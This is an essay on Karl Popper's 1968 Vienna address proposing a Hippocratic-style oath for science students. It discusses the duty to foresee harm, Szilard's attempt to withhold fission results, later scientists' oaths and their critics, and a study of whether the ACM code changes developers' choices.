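# Karl Popper's "The Moral Responsibility of the Scientist" and his proposed Hippocratic oath

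## The 1968 address and the three parts of the oath

"The Moral Responsibility of the Scientist" is an address the philosopher Karl Popper gave in Vienna on 3 September 1968. Popper argued that scientists are no longer responsible only for searching for truth, because almost any knowledge may now be put to use. He sketched a promise for science students to make at the start of their training, modeled on the Hippocratic Oath, the ancient Greek oath of physicians. Popper's oath has three parts: a duty to further knowledge, a duty of respect and loyalty within a scientific tradition, and an overriding loyalty to humanity.

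Popper (1902–1994) grew up in Vienna. According to the British Academy's memoir of him, he left home and school at sixteen, tried manual work, and then became a cabinet-maker's apprentice while nominally enrolled at the university. He left Austria in 1937, expecting the Nazis to annex it, and became known worldwide in 1945 with *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He later became Professor of Logic and Scientific Method at the London School of Economics, according to The New York Review of Books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* says that most people in the field regard him as one of the greatest philosophers of science of the twentieth century.

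Fallibilism, the view that any knowledge may be mistaken and must stay open to criticism, is the part of Popper's philosophy that matters most for the oath. "All human knowledge is fallible and therefore uncertain," he said in a 1982 lecture quoted in The Marginalian (2017). He still held that truth is not relative and is worth looking for. In his view, scientists do look for it and may even find it, but they can never be certain that they have.

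Popper gave the address in 1968 at a special session on science and ethics at the 14th International Congress of Philosophy in Vienna. Participants in a colloquium in Salzburg had received early drafts of the session's papers and discussed them a few days earlier, as Weingartner and Zecha explain in *Induction, Physics and Ethics*, the colloquium volume of 1970. The University of Klagenfurt's *The Writings of Karl Popper* (2025), the standard reference, lists that volume along with the first printing, in the magazine *Encounter* in March 1969. Popper enlarged the text for an Oslo peace bulletin in 1971 and revised it again for a collection of essays published in 1994, so the Salzburg critics were responding to an earlier draft than the version most people now read. The address is chapter 6 of the collection's later Routledge printing, Popper's *The Myth of the Framework* (1996). The Arabic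 translation of the collection, Popper's *أسطورة الإطار*, also includes the complete address, though a note there dates the *Encounter* printing to March 1968, half a year before Popper spoke.

### Why the search for truth stopped being enough

Popper began by playing down his own authority. He said that the organisers had chosen the subject, that he doubted he could do much to solve its problems, and that he had accepted because he thought everyone was in more or less the same position. He took the session's title to be a euphemism for nuclear and biological war, but wanted to approach that subject from a broader perspective.

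Popper began by saying that pure scientists, who study nature without a practical aim, once had only one responsibility beyond those everyone has, which was to search for truth and develop their subject as well as they could. As far as Popper knew, James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote down the equations of electricity and magnetism, had little reason to worry about how they might be used. Heinrich Hertz, who first produced radio waves in a laboratory, perhaps never thought about the question. Popper called this a happy situation but said it belonged to the past. He argued that all pure science may now become applied science, and he extended the claim to pure scholarship of every kind.

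Popper claims only that any result may be used, so scientists can no longer count on working in a field that is safely useless. Maxwell and Hertz are slightly odd examples to use as evidence of a change, though, because their work led to radio and radar. If their results were applicable too, something else must have changed. The philosopher Stanisław Rainko argues in *Nauka i moralna odpowiedzialnosc uczonych*, a Polish review of the Salzburg volume, that results had come to move into use faster and to have wider and deeper social consequences. That seems the stronger version of the argument, because Maxwell died before anyone sent a radio message, whereas a physicist of 1968 could expect to live to see the consequences.

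Late in the address, Popper based scientists' responsibility for the consequences of their work on a general principle that people have a special responsibility wherever they have special power or special knowledge. He argued that usually only scientists can gauge what their discoveries imply, because laypeople and politicians do not know enough, and he thought this was as true of new farm chemicals as of new weapons. He borrowed the slogan *sagesse oblige* ("wisdom obliges"), an adaptation of *noblesse oblige*, from another speaker, André Mercier. When pure knowledge had no applications, a pure scientist had special knowledge only about the truth of a theory. Once that knowledge can be applied, the scientist also knows, or is better placed than others to find out, what it might do. Whether scientists can actually foresee harm is a separate question.

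Popper spent a good part of the address on weapons, the most obvious case of a scientist's moral responsibility. He found it too simple to say, as some people did, that scientists should withdraw from every war effort and support disarmament whatever the consequences, even by one side alone. He argued that fear of mutual destruction had so far prevented nuclear war, and that atomic bombs had been dropped on Japan even though it had none. He called the decision to use the bomb at all a very difficult question, but faulted the scientists who had favoured it for not insisting on a purely military target. He would not blame a scientist who felt their country was under threat and worked on its defence.

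Popper thought that even a just war can get out of control, and he doubted that there had ever been one without crimes on both sides. In his view, once war has broken out, scientists are in the same terrible position as other citizens, and nobody can relieve them of responsibility. He argued from the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders that the Allied statesmen and lawyers who set them up had accepted each person's conscience as the final authority on whether to resist an order, so they could not then tell a citizen or a scientist simply to obey.

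So the bomb makes the argument more important but no easier to settle. Popper insisted that the responsibility extends beyond war. He thought a social scientist who discovers an instrument of power that might one day endanger freedom should warn people about it and then work on countermeasures.

### An oath for beginners

Applied science has had this problem for much longer, and Popper credited the Greeks with raising it first. Hippocrates supposedly wrote the oath in the fourth or fifth century BCE, though Public Discourse notes that modern scholars dispute his authorship. Popper thought the oath was a marvellous document, though some of its main ideas might need another look, and he divided it into three parts. In the first, the apprentice physician acknowledges a deep personal obligation to the teacher. In the second, the apprentice promises to carry on the tradition of the craft, keep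 its standards high, guided by the idea that life is sacred, and pass those standards on to students. In the third, the physician promises to enter a house only to help the sick and to keep secret whatever he learns there.

Popper was struck that the ancient Hippocratic oath, as he read it, was sworn by apprentices at the start of their training. Most people now associate the oath with graduation, and *Medical commencement oaths* describes the modern kind as a solemn promise that medical graduates make in public. According to MercatorNet's *I swear by Apollo, the healer*, the oath became a formal part of a graduation ceremony only in 1804, in France. Popper himself had taken an oath derived from the Hippocratic one when he graduated from the University of Vienna.

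Popper had practical reasons for involving students. Discussions of the scientist's responsibility tend to overlook them, although students who hope to do original work worry about what they will one day have to answer for, and talking about it early would help them. Moral discussion also tends to become too abstract, and Popper thought that teachers and students would have to be more concrete if they drafted an actual promise together. One could add, though Popper did not, that beginners can still choose a different problem or teacher, while graduates have already picked a field and very likely have a stake in it.

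An apprentice's oath also places obligations on the teacher. Universities in 1968 were producing more and more specialists, and Popper complained that they often trained doctoral students merely to make specialised measurements, without telling them what problem the measurements were meant to help solve. He called this irresponsible and a kind of breach of the Hippocratic Oath by the teacher. It also prepares students badly for the rest of what he wanted from them, because someone who does not know what a measurement is for is unlikely to see what else people could do with it.

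### Knowledge, tradition, humanity

Popper proposed his own version of the oath, which would rearrange the ancient ideas by importance and make them more general. It starts with knowledge and moves the teacher, who comes first in the old oath, to second place.

For Popper, the first duty of every serious student is to further the growth of knowledge by taking part in the search for truth, or for better approximations to it. Even the greatest thinkers make mistakes, but Popper did not let students use this as an excuse. They must set high standards for their own work and work hard to keep raising them. They must also keep reminding themselves, especially when science is applied, that our knowledge is limited and fallible and our ignorance unlimited. Rainko interprets the first duty as eliminating error more than reaching truth. This fits fallibilism well, since finding an error is a practical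 goal for a student.

This part of the oath contains a theory of knowledge because Popper thought a proper sense of how little we know was the antidote to the temptation of treating science as a way to increase one's own power. He blamed Francis Bacon's slogan that knowledge is power for making this view of science attractive. (Rainko fairly objects that Bacon meant human power over nature.) Ackermann (2024), in *The cultural struggle for interpretive sovereignty*, puts this part first of the three when she argues that the address still matters.

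In the second part, Popper says that the student belongs to a tradition and a community. Students owe respect to everyone who has contributed to the search for truth, and loyalty to the teachers who freely shared their knowledge and enthusiasm. They also owe criticism to all these people, and above all to themselves. They should beware of intellectual arrogance and try not to follow intellectual fashions blindly. A student who finds a hole in a teacher's proof and says so is keeping the promise, because this kind of loyalty cannot mean agreement or silence. Popper knew that the ancient oath could go wrong on this point when a profession reads it as a private ethics that binds colleagues to one another. He hoped that students would debate the difference between morality and professional etiquette.

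The third part is the student's overriding loyalty to humanity as a whole, which resembles a physician's loyalty to patients and comes before anything due to teachers or colleagues. Because any kind of study may produce results that affect many lives, the student must constantly try to foresee and guard against danger and possible misuse, even if the student never wanted anyone to apply the results. This duty of foresight rules out Hertz's defence of not being interested in applications.

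This part of the oath corresponds to the ancient promise about patients, but it leaves out the physician's duty to keep the secrets of the house. By the end of the address, Popper was giving scientists something close to a duty to speak up, telling them to draw attention to the unintended consequences of their work from the first sign of them.

Popper did not spell out what loyalty to humanity consists in. The closest he came was a principle from his earlier political writing, that public policy should aim first to prevent avoidable suffering and should leave happiness mostly to private initiative. He hoped that work on the oath would lead people to consider this principle, but he denied that it was the supreme moral principle, since he thought there was no such thing. Max Black, the philosopher who chaired the ethics section at Salzburg, was unconvinced. According to Rainko, Black pointed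 out that beyond plain cases like hunger and physical pain, what counts as suffering depends a good deal on the culture and the person.

Popper was clear that loyalty to humanity overrides loyalty to one's teachers. He was less explicit about conflicts between loyalty to humanity and the growth of knowledge. He arranged the parts of the oath by importance and put knowledge first, but called only the last part, loyalty to humanity, overriding. The best way to reconcile these is to interpret him as meaning that knowledge comes first in the student's everyday work, while loyalty to humanity prevails when the two conflict. The comparison with physicians supports this reading, since a doctor's duty to advance medicine does not permit harming the patient.

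In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student joins a chemist who is developing a pesticide. The research is good, and the chemist shares it generously. After some months, the student begins to suspect that a variant of the compound would work as a weapon.

Under the first part of the oath, the student should keep working to a high standard, which includes testing the suspicion, because a beginner may be as wrong about a danger as about a discovery. Under the second part, the student should take the worry to the teacher, which is not disloyal. If the teacher replies that how the work is used is someone else's responsibility, that answer would have been respectable for a pure scientist in Maxwell's day, but it is not acceptable under Popper's oath. The student's debt to the teacher then no longer comes first.

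The student knows whose interests come first, but it is much less clear what would serve them. The student might press for a safer compound, leave, or warn people outside the laboratory, though a warning could also give the idea to someone who would misuse it. If the chemist were working to defend the country against an attack, Popper's remarks on just wars suggest that he would not blame the chemist or the student for carrying on.

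### How tentatively Popper meant it

Popper called his version very tentative, at best a proposal for reopening the discussion, and said it was marginal to the session's subject. He did not want anyone to impose it. If students objected, he thought teachers should ask them for an alternative or for their reasons. Even that would serve his purpose of getting students to see why these questions matter and keeping them arguing. He did not expect such discussions to solve any of the large problems, but he thought keeping scientists' sense of responsibility alive was one of the few things anybody could do.

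Rainko describes Popper's position as the most extreme at Salzburg on whether to codify the ethics of science, and reports an objection from a participant named Vetter. Some scientists would presumably decline a voluntary oath, while a compulsory one would not motivate anyone, and motivation was Popper's aim. In the final text, Popper makes the oath voluntary and accepts that some will decline it. Black suggested a charter of scientists' rights and duties instead. The participants preferred this and appointed a committee, headed by Black, to write it.

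## The duty to foresee harm

Popper's proposed oath would require students of every subject to "constantly try to foresee, and guard against, any possible danger" or misuse (quoted in English by Hainscho, 2023, in *Critical Rationalism and Post-Truth*). In the last lines of the address, Popper said that the main problem for social scientists is the unintended consequences of our actions, which are often hard to foresee. He thought natural scientists should also foresee such consequences as far as they can, because they had become so involved in applications.

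Popper's sentence about an obligation to foresee unintended consequences concerns natural scientists. In his text, social scientists study such consequences, and he asked them in particular to warn people about new instruments of power and to look for countermeasures. These passages are easy to confuse. Ackermann, for example, presents foreseeing unintended consequences as a particular obligation of social scientists and accuses many American social scientists of failing in it.

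Misuse also differs from unintended consequences because it requires someone who wants to do harm. A chemist who has made a new pesticide can guard against misuse by imagining what an enemy would do with the compound. But farmers who follow the label may still poison a river without meaning any harm. Most of Popper's examples near the end of the address were unintended consequences. He mentioned overpopulation, atomic waste and even the peaceful use of atomic energy as dangers that only scientists could foresee.

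He then wondered whether scientists knew enough to do it. Some seemed to him well aware of their responsibilities and others quite indifferent, and he thought nobody was worrying enough about the general effects of rapid technical progress.

### Can anyone predict what knowledge will do?

Popper had a deeper reason to doubt it than he mentioned in 1968. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have shown, on strictly logical grounds, that nobody can predict the future course of history. His target was historicism, the view that history follows laws which social scientists can discover and use to make forecasts. *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines the proof, which is that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow.

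Mises Wire identifies the claim about future knowledge as the key step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if we could predict what we will know, we would already know it. Anyone who had predicted Maxwell's equations term by term in 1850 would have discovered them then. People do often seem able to predict a discovery without making it, as when a doctor expects that somebody will find a vaccine. But such predictions help less than one might hope in foreseeing harm, because the harm a discovery does usually depends on the details.

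This is a problem for the oath. The effects of a scientific result depend on how people later use it, which depends on what they learn in the meantime. Hertz's radio waves could be used to find aircraft only after other people had invented aircraft and much else. If Hertz could not have predicted those inventions, he could not have predicted radar, and it seems odd to say that he had a duty to. Popper did not discuss this problem in the address, so the replies below draw on things he said elsewhere and are not a defence he gave himself.

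The easiest reply is that Popper only asked scientists to try. A scientist who thinks hard about possible dangers and misses one has done nothing wrong, just like a doctor who examines a patient carefully and misses a tumour. The wording supports this reply, since the oath includes the phrase "try to foresee" and Popper asks in the closing lines for foresight only as far as possible. The reply also fits his fallibilism, because he never thought the duty to search for truth was a duty to find it.

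Trying to foresee harm makes sense only where there is some chance of success. Nobody has a duty to try to guess next week's lottery numbers. Popper made a similar point in a 1963 lecture, "Science: Problems, Aims, Responsibilities", when he objected to telling millions of citizens that they were all responsible for preventing nuclear war. He said road accidents are everyone's responsibility because everyone uses the roads and anyone can make a mistake. But only a few political and military leaders could do anything tangible about nuclear war, and he thought spreading guilt about it might even add to the danger. By the same reasoning, scientists can have a duty to foresee harm only if some useful kind of foresight is possible.

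The journal *Philosophy* carried an argument about this in the 1970s. Robert Hoffman's *Scientific Research and Moral Rectitude* (1975) defended freedom of inquiry against people who would uphold it only where a discovery does no harm to mankind. In *Scientific Research and Discretion* (1978), Hanly says Hoffman had two arguments, both meant to show that these critics make a logical mistake. One of Hoffman's points was that nobody can state categorically, before an inquiry, whether its outcome will harm mankind.

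Andrew Belsey, a philosopher in Cardiff, replied under the same title as Popper's address. In *The Moral Responsibility of the Scientist* (1978), Belsey accepted Hoffman's point about certainty but said that we may still be able to estimate whether harm is likely. He imagined a physicist whose fusion research would probably cause an uncontrolled nuclear explosion. Nobody would seriously defend the physicist's right to do this in a crowded city. If someone answers that the physicist could still do it alone on a desert island, they have already conceded that research has to answer to morality. (Hanly added that, on Hoffman's view, it would be just as senseless to praise scientists for discoveries that turn out well.)

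I think this rules out certainty as the standard, but the example is easier than Popper's problem. The experiment itself causes the explosion, and the physicist already knows enough physics to expect it, whereas Popper was mostly worried about what other people would later do with a result. Belsey also went further than Popper, because he wanted to limit freedom of inquiry where harm is likely, while Popper wanted scientists to take on the duty themselves.

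### Conditional predictions

A better reply starts from Popper's own distinction between prophecy, which says what will happen, and scientific prediction, which says what will happen if certain conditions hold. The preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* allows for predictions of the second kind, in economics for example. Farnam Street quotes Popper's example of a caterpillar: watching a single one, however carefully, will not help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Human history is also a single case. But a chemist can test repeatedly what a pesticide does to fish, and can then say, without knowing anything about the future of chemistry, that fish will die if the concentration in a river goes above a certain level.

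The duty of foresight therefore becomes more manageable. Scientists have to consider what someone could do with a new result combined with existing knowledge. On this reading, Hertz bears fairly little blame, because too much of the other relevant knowledge was missing in the 1880s. This reading also justifies the word "constantly" in the oath, because the missing knowledge emerges over time, and an honest assessment made when a paper comes out may be badly out of date ten years later.

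In the 1963 lecture, Popper made a conditional prediction of his own about campaigners for unilateral nuclear disarmament. He greatly admired the philosopher Bertrand Russell but saw nothing to recommend in proposals of this kind. Relying on the same view of deterrence as in the Vienna address, he complained that the campaigners never considered what might happen if their propaganda worked better. It could seriously weaken people's will to resist and so hasten the nuclear attack that the campaigners wanted to prevent.

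This is a good example of an unintended consequence, because the campaigners wanted the exact opposite. It is less impressive as a forecast, because nobody could test it and a campaigner could answer with another conditional prediction, in which both sides keep their weapons and a false alarm starts a war. Both predictions are plausible, but being conditional does not make them reliable. The chemist's prediction about fish is much better because the chemist can check it.

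Hainscho finds a similar problem in arguments about climate change. Someone who accepts climate science thinks a carbon tax is the responsible policy, while someone who denies it thinks it is responsible to stop a tax that would damage the economy. Both could invoke Popper's oath. Hainscho concludes that a sense of responsibility is not enough, and that people also have to act on hypotheses they are willing to revise in response to criticism.

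### Correcting what nobody foresaw

In politics, Popper's standard remedy for unforeseeable consequences was to make changes in small steps. According to the *Introduction* to a Cambridge collection on his philosophy, Popper held that any policy is likely to have unforeseen consequences, so we should distrust rulers who want to impose a complete blueprint on society, even from the best of motives. Small changes give people a chance to notice what has gone wrong and undo it.

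The same approach works for a lot of applied science. A company can try a pesticide in a few fields before selling it to a whole country. Its chemists then don't have to predict every effect, and can concentrate on the much smaller number that would be hard to reverse. They still have to look for mistakes and admit them, because a trial is useless if nobody reports the harm it reveals, such as dead fish.

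Popper later made this into a professional ethics. He presented it in *Duldsamkeit und intellektuelle Verantwortlichkeit* (1982), a lecture he gave in Tübingen in 1981 and again in Vienna the next year. Its English counterpart, *Toleration and Intellectual Responsibility*, came out in 1987. Popper began with the old professional ethics, which he admitted he might be caricaturing a little. It required experts to be authorities and to know everything in their field. It did not permit mistakes, so experts covered them up, and colleagues protected one another's authority. Popper thought this was intellectually dishonest and a particular problem in medicine.

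Popper proposed twelve principles to replace it. Nobody can avoid all mistakes, or even all avoidable ones, but scientists must still do their best to avoid them. They should look for errors even in the best-tested theories, and Popper thought that finding a fault in a widely used practical procedure could be an important discovery. He called covering up a mistake the greatest intellectual sin. Scientists also need others to find their mistakes, especially people who grew up with different ideas, and should be grateful for the correction. Popper and the physician Neil McIntyre made the case to doctors in the *British Medical Journal* in 1983. Hainscho quotes them as saying that "there can be no authorities".

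These principles change what counts as failing in the duty to foresee harm. A chemist who overlooks a side effect has made an ordinary mistake, but noticing it and keeping quiet is seriously wrong. This reply seems to me the most convincing because people can do what it requires and others can check whether they have.

Learning from error has a drawback, however. *Ethical universality in medicine* (2026), which defends a similar view of error in medical ethics, observes that advances have typically followed the recognition of harmful or inadequate practices. Those advances are encouraging, but patients suffered first. Andrews notes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that courts, too, mostly react to obvious wrongs and that lawmakers often want evidence of harm before they act. A scientist who sees a danger early may therefore be the only person able to do anything about it.

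Some mistakes leave nobody able to learn from them. People can recover from a bad pesticide used in one valley, but they might not recover from a full nuclear war. Publication is also hard to reverse, since scientists can retract a paper but cannot make readers forget a true result. In such cases, small steps and corrections come too late, so scientists have to rely on foresight.

### Leo Szilard and the fission papers

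The physicist Leo Szilard had this kind of foresight. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine. Szilard read about it and soon realised that if some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. This was a very good conditional prediction, made without knowing which element might do this, or whether any would. The answer came around the start of 1939, when news spread that the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium in Berlin.

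In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, and raised the idea of withholding results on whether splitting uranium releases neutrons. He warned that if it did, the work might lead to bombs. The next month Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in New York, and so did Enrico Fermi's group at the same university. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with a request that the *Physical Review* delay their papers. Joliot's group published its own result in *Nature* that March and refused to stop publishing, so the New York physicists let their papers appear too. In April the Paris group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

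It is hard to imagine a scientist foreseeing harm much better than Szilard did. He identified the danger and the mechanism years ahead, and he knew many of the people whose agreement he needed. He failed because one group could undo the restraint of all the others. Popper's oath joins "foresee" and "guard against" in a single phrase, but guarding against a danger that one person can foresee alone may take the cooperation of everyone in the field. I am not sure the oath would have helped even if every physicist had sworn it, because Joliot could have kept it as he understood it and still believed that open science was better for humanity.

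Physicists in the United States agreed to hold back fission papers in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. Szilard withheld a measurement on graphite, a material that can slow neutrons in a reactor. German physicists wrongly gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce, so the secrecy may well have done some good. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 urging him to build a bomb.

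Szilard also worked on a countermeasure. In 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. The American government then built its own, and by July 1945 Szilard was collecting signatures against using it on Japan unless the Japanese had first refused publicly stated surrender terms. Although he had foreseen the weapon, he could not control how his own side used it.

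Jacob Bronowski, who had helped study the damage at Nagasaki, thought that scientists should not keep dangerous discoveries secret. AIP's *Discoveries Unintended Consequences and the Values of Science* quotes him calling anyone who discovered the destructive effects of atomic energy and withheld the discovery "a maniac", because such a person has no idea what else people could make of it. He also said that scientists have no special competence to decide what a nation should do with its knowledge.

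Popper could accept much of this. He thought scientists have special knowledge of what a discovery might do, which is different from knowing what society should do about it. This suggests scientists should usually warn the public and let others help decide. But Szilard could not easily have done that in 1939, because a public warning would also have reached the German government.

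## Whether an oath changes what scientists do

A scientist who foresees harm still has to act on it, and an oath could help. Popper hoped that writing and discussing a promise would shape students before they had careers to protect. Swearing an oath in public also lets other people hold the scientist to it. The oath might protect employees, who could cite it when refusing an order, and a professional body could punish anyone who broke it.

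Wording that suits one of these purposes may be useless for another. A disciplinary panel needs a rule precise enough to apply to a case, and would probably struggle to decide whether a chemist had constantly tried to foresee misuse. The same wording could be useful in a seminar, where students can argue about what it would have required of Szilard.

### Proposals after Popper

Most later campaigners relied on public commitment. Meredith Thring, a British engineering professor, suggested an oath in 1971. *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath*, an article in The Scientist, reports that a revised version had 19 initial signatories by 1987, including three Nobel laureates. Famous signatories attract attention, but they also have the least to fear from an employer. According to Science for Peace, a Canadian group, Eric Fawcett and Peter Wills urged scientists to add a note to every publication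 wishing that no agency would ever gain a military benefit from it.

The best-known proposal came from the physicist Joseph Rotblat. A PBS article describes him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, on ethical grounds. In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995), Rotblat said he had always linked science with benefit to people and never imagined spending half his life trying to avert a danger that science had created. He thought it was time for ethical guidelines for scientists, perhaps as a voluntary Hippocratic oath. Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath* (1997) reports that when he called for an oath again in London two years later, an audience member pointed out that the student group Student Pugwash USA was already promoting one. Rotblat endorsed the students' wording in the journal *Science* in 1999.

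Students who sign the Pugwash pledge promise to work for a better world and to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act. They also promise never to use what they have learned for any purpose "intended to harm human beings or the environment". The promise to consider ethical implications overlaps with Popper's duty of foresight. The promise about harm is much narrower than that duty because it covers only intended harm, and most of the dangers Popper mentioned near the end of his address were unintended. The pledge also leaves out the first two parts of his oath, on knowledge and on the scientific tradition.

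Rotblat's reasons for a pledge were closer to Popper's than the pledge's wording was. Rotblat thought it would have at least symbolic value and might get young scientists thinking about wider issues. But he wanted them to take it when they received their degrees, while Popper wanted it taken at the start of their training.

Woodley and Ullah (2012), in *Do scientists need an equivalent of the Hippocratic Oath*, call Rotblat's Nobel lecture the first time anyone suggested such an oath, but Thring had suggested one 24 years earlier and Popper 27 years earlier. It is unclear whether Rotblat drew on Popper. The resemblance is weak evidence that he did, since anyone who compares scientists with doctors might think of an oath. A later article in Physics World makes that comparison without relying on Popper, on the grounds that a patient's life is in the doctor's hands and scientists now have a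 somewhat similar role in relation to humanity. A text from British Pugwash (2003) even shows a small sign of independence from Popper, because it supports an oath by quoting Francis Bacon's advice to seek knowledge for "the benefit and use of life", and Popper had blamed Bacon for making science look like a route to power.

The biologist John Sulston, who led the British part of the project to sequence the human genome, suggested a clear code of conduct, "a Hippocratic oath as it were", in the *Biochemical Journal* in 2001. Scientists would declare that they intended to cause no harm and to be wholly truthful in public. The declaration would also protect them from employers who might prefer them "to be economical with the truth", as Woodley and Ullah quote him. Sulston shared Popper's concern about harm but worried more about commercial conflicts of interest and public distrust than about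 weapons. His promise to cause no harm is also stricter than Popper's if taken literally, because a careful scientist may cause harm that nobody could have foreseen.

An oath alone gives an employee fairly little protection. A company can replace someone who refuses, unless the law forbids it or the replacements refuse too. Some campaigners in continental Europe considered an insurance scheme for such employees but found it too costly, so they set up a fund for institutes that would employ "refugee" scientists. Protection matters because insiders are sometimes the only people who know about a problem. At the 1997 London meeting, the astronomer Martin Rees said that the failure of the X-ray laser, an American weapons project, would never have come to light if scientists had not told Congress.

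David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chose a code of conduct, which he presented in 2007, though the press called it a Hippocratic oath. Its seven principles are grouped under rigour, respect and responsibility. The code partly overlaps with the duty of foresight, since it says scientists should minimise and justify any adverse effect of their work on people, animals and the environment. It also says they should discuss the issues that science raises for society and listen to people's concerns.

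King also wanted to restore confidence in the honesty of research after scandals such as the disgrace of the cloning researcher Hwang Woo-suk. His principles against corruption and misleading the public are specific enough for an employer or a professional body to enforce, though the code lists no penalties. The code also requires work to be lawful. Popper's oath has no such clause, and his remarks on Nuremberg suggest why he might have resisted making one central. As with Rotblat, the overlap does not show that Sulston or King borrowed from Popper.

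Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore has probably come closest to Popper's own approach. Bettridge, Cook and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Scientist's Oath* that the medical school's graduate students wrote an oath for a ceremony, first held in 2014, for doctoral students who have passed their qualifying exams. The students discussed which values to include, and they keep revising the text. Those who take the oath promise intellectual rigour and respect for truth, honour earlier scientists, and acknowledge that their work is for the benefit of all humanity. These commitments cover a surprising amount of Popper's oath, although the article cites Rotblat and not Popper.

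The Hopkins oath leaves out the duty of foresight, as students do not promise to look for dangers or misuse. Bettridge and colleagues defend the oath mainly as a way to win public trust. They cite a survey in which 69% of Americans rated physicians' ethical standards as high or very high, and suggest that the Hippocratic Oath helps explain this. But they also point out that people meet doctors all the time, while 81% of Americans could not name a living scientist. Familiarity could explain much of the difference in trust. Bettridge and colleagues give no data on whether the oath has changed anyone's behavior.

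### Objections from scientists

In 2000 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) held a meeting on whether scientists should have an oath. The association's research had identified sixteen twentieth-century oaths for scientists or engineers, most from after 1970. The participants broadly agreed to be tolerant towards people developing oaths and not to patronise them, but concluded that an oath "posed very serious risks for the scientific community".

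One risk was that someone would use an oath to suppress research. Irving Lerch, who handled international affairs for the American Physical Society, explained this worry at an AAAS symposium in San Francisco in February 2001. He recalled the American oaths of the 1950s, which were meant to rid universities of socialists and had disastrous results. He feared that guiding science in the name of social virtue would give an authoritarian elite power over it.

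This objection is strong against a compulsory oath but weaker against Popper's, which has no enforcer and leaves each student to judge what the promise requires. But a voluntary oath may not stay voluntary. Rotblat said in 2001 that there were moves to include the pledge in degree ceremonies. Lerch would have had good reason to worry about Woodley and Ullah's proposal for an international panel to write an oath or code that could then be enforced worldwide.

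Another objection at the AAAS meeting was that some scientists would refuse any oath on principle. Popper expected refusals, and they do little harm to his plan, because a student who explains why they won't swear is already having the discussion he wanted. Refusals are a bigger problem for an oath meant to stop dangerous work, since the people who refuse may be the ones who do that work. The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn, who saw no need for an oath, told Ullah that one would be fine for weapons if everybody took it and refused to do the research. Getting everybody to agree would be hard, as Szilard found when Joliot refused to withhold his fission results from publication.

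Participants also doubted that scientists could agree on what an oath should contain. Vivian Weil, who directed a centre for professional ethics in Illinois, had collected 101 existing or proposed codes from scientists and engineers around the world. Lerch added that work one culture considers socially constructive may look like exploitation to another, so any wording would need constant renegotiation. Such disagreement is a problem for a single oath covering all of science, but Popper could let each class write its own, and much of the benefit would come from arguing over the wording. In 2001 Peter Blair, the head of the research society Sigma Xi, was sceptical that one oath could apply widely, but thought the spirit of the discussions might matter more than the oath.

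Steve Farrar reported in *Times Higher Education* in 2001 that the AAAS committee on scientific freedom and responsibility had found the oath neither practical nor useful. The committee's chairman said it would drop the idea because there was "such tepid interest in it". Rotblat admitted this was a blow, but said thousands of young scientists had signed.

### Deciding for the public

Some critics at the AAAS meeting argued that creating knowledge is separate from using it. Lewis Wolpert, a developmental biologist at University College London, made this argument most fully in a 2002 reply to Rotblat on the Nobel Prize website. He held that reliable scientific knowledge is morally neutral, and that ethical questions arise only when someone applies it to make a product. He also argued that nobody can predict what research will discover or how people will use it. For instance, the biologists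 who moved cell nuclei into frog eggs in the 1960s wanted to know whether genes switch off permanently as an embryo develops, and they produced cloned frogs only incidentally.

Wolpert also objected to giving scientists more authority. He did not think scientists or other experts alone should make ethical decisions that affect the public, because their values may differ from the public's. He thought elected representatives in a democracy should decide how to use knowledge. Scientists' extra duty, in his view, was to make public both their work and its possible applications.

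That last duty requires some version of the duty of foresight, since scientists cannot tell the public about possible applications without first trying to think of them. Wolpert is therefore closer to Popper than he might seem. The frog example is a fair warning that scientists will miss some applications, but Popper only asked them to try to foresee what they could.

Popper's overriding loyalty ranks only a scientist's own obligations. Whether it claims the authority that Wolpert objected to depends on how the scientist acts on it. A chemist does not take a decision away from anyone by refusing to work on a poison or by warning the public. Refusing is a decision about the chemist's own labour, and elected representatives remain free to hire someone else. A warning helps other people decide.

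Secrecy is harder to defend in this way. When Szilard withheld his measurement on graphite, he made a choice that affected millions of people who could not know about it. Popper's phrase "guard against" seems to permit such secrecy, and Wolpert's objection is strong here. The best reply is probably that publishing would also have been a decision on the public's behalf, and an irreversible one.

Wolpert also objected that the Pugwash pledge, as he read it, would bar any scientist who signed it from ever working for the army. He asked whether anyone would have praised Western physicists for refusing to build the bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war. This objection does not apply to Popper's oath, because Popper had already declined to blame scientists who work to defend a threatened country.

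### Experiments on codes and oaths

Experiments can test the objection that an oath would make scientists look good without changing their behaviour. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then said what they would do in 11 situations based on real dilemmas.

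The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. In another, developers could take company data home on a personal drive to keep working. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would do so, as did six of the 56 who had not.

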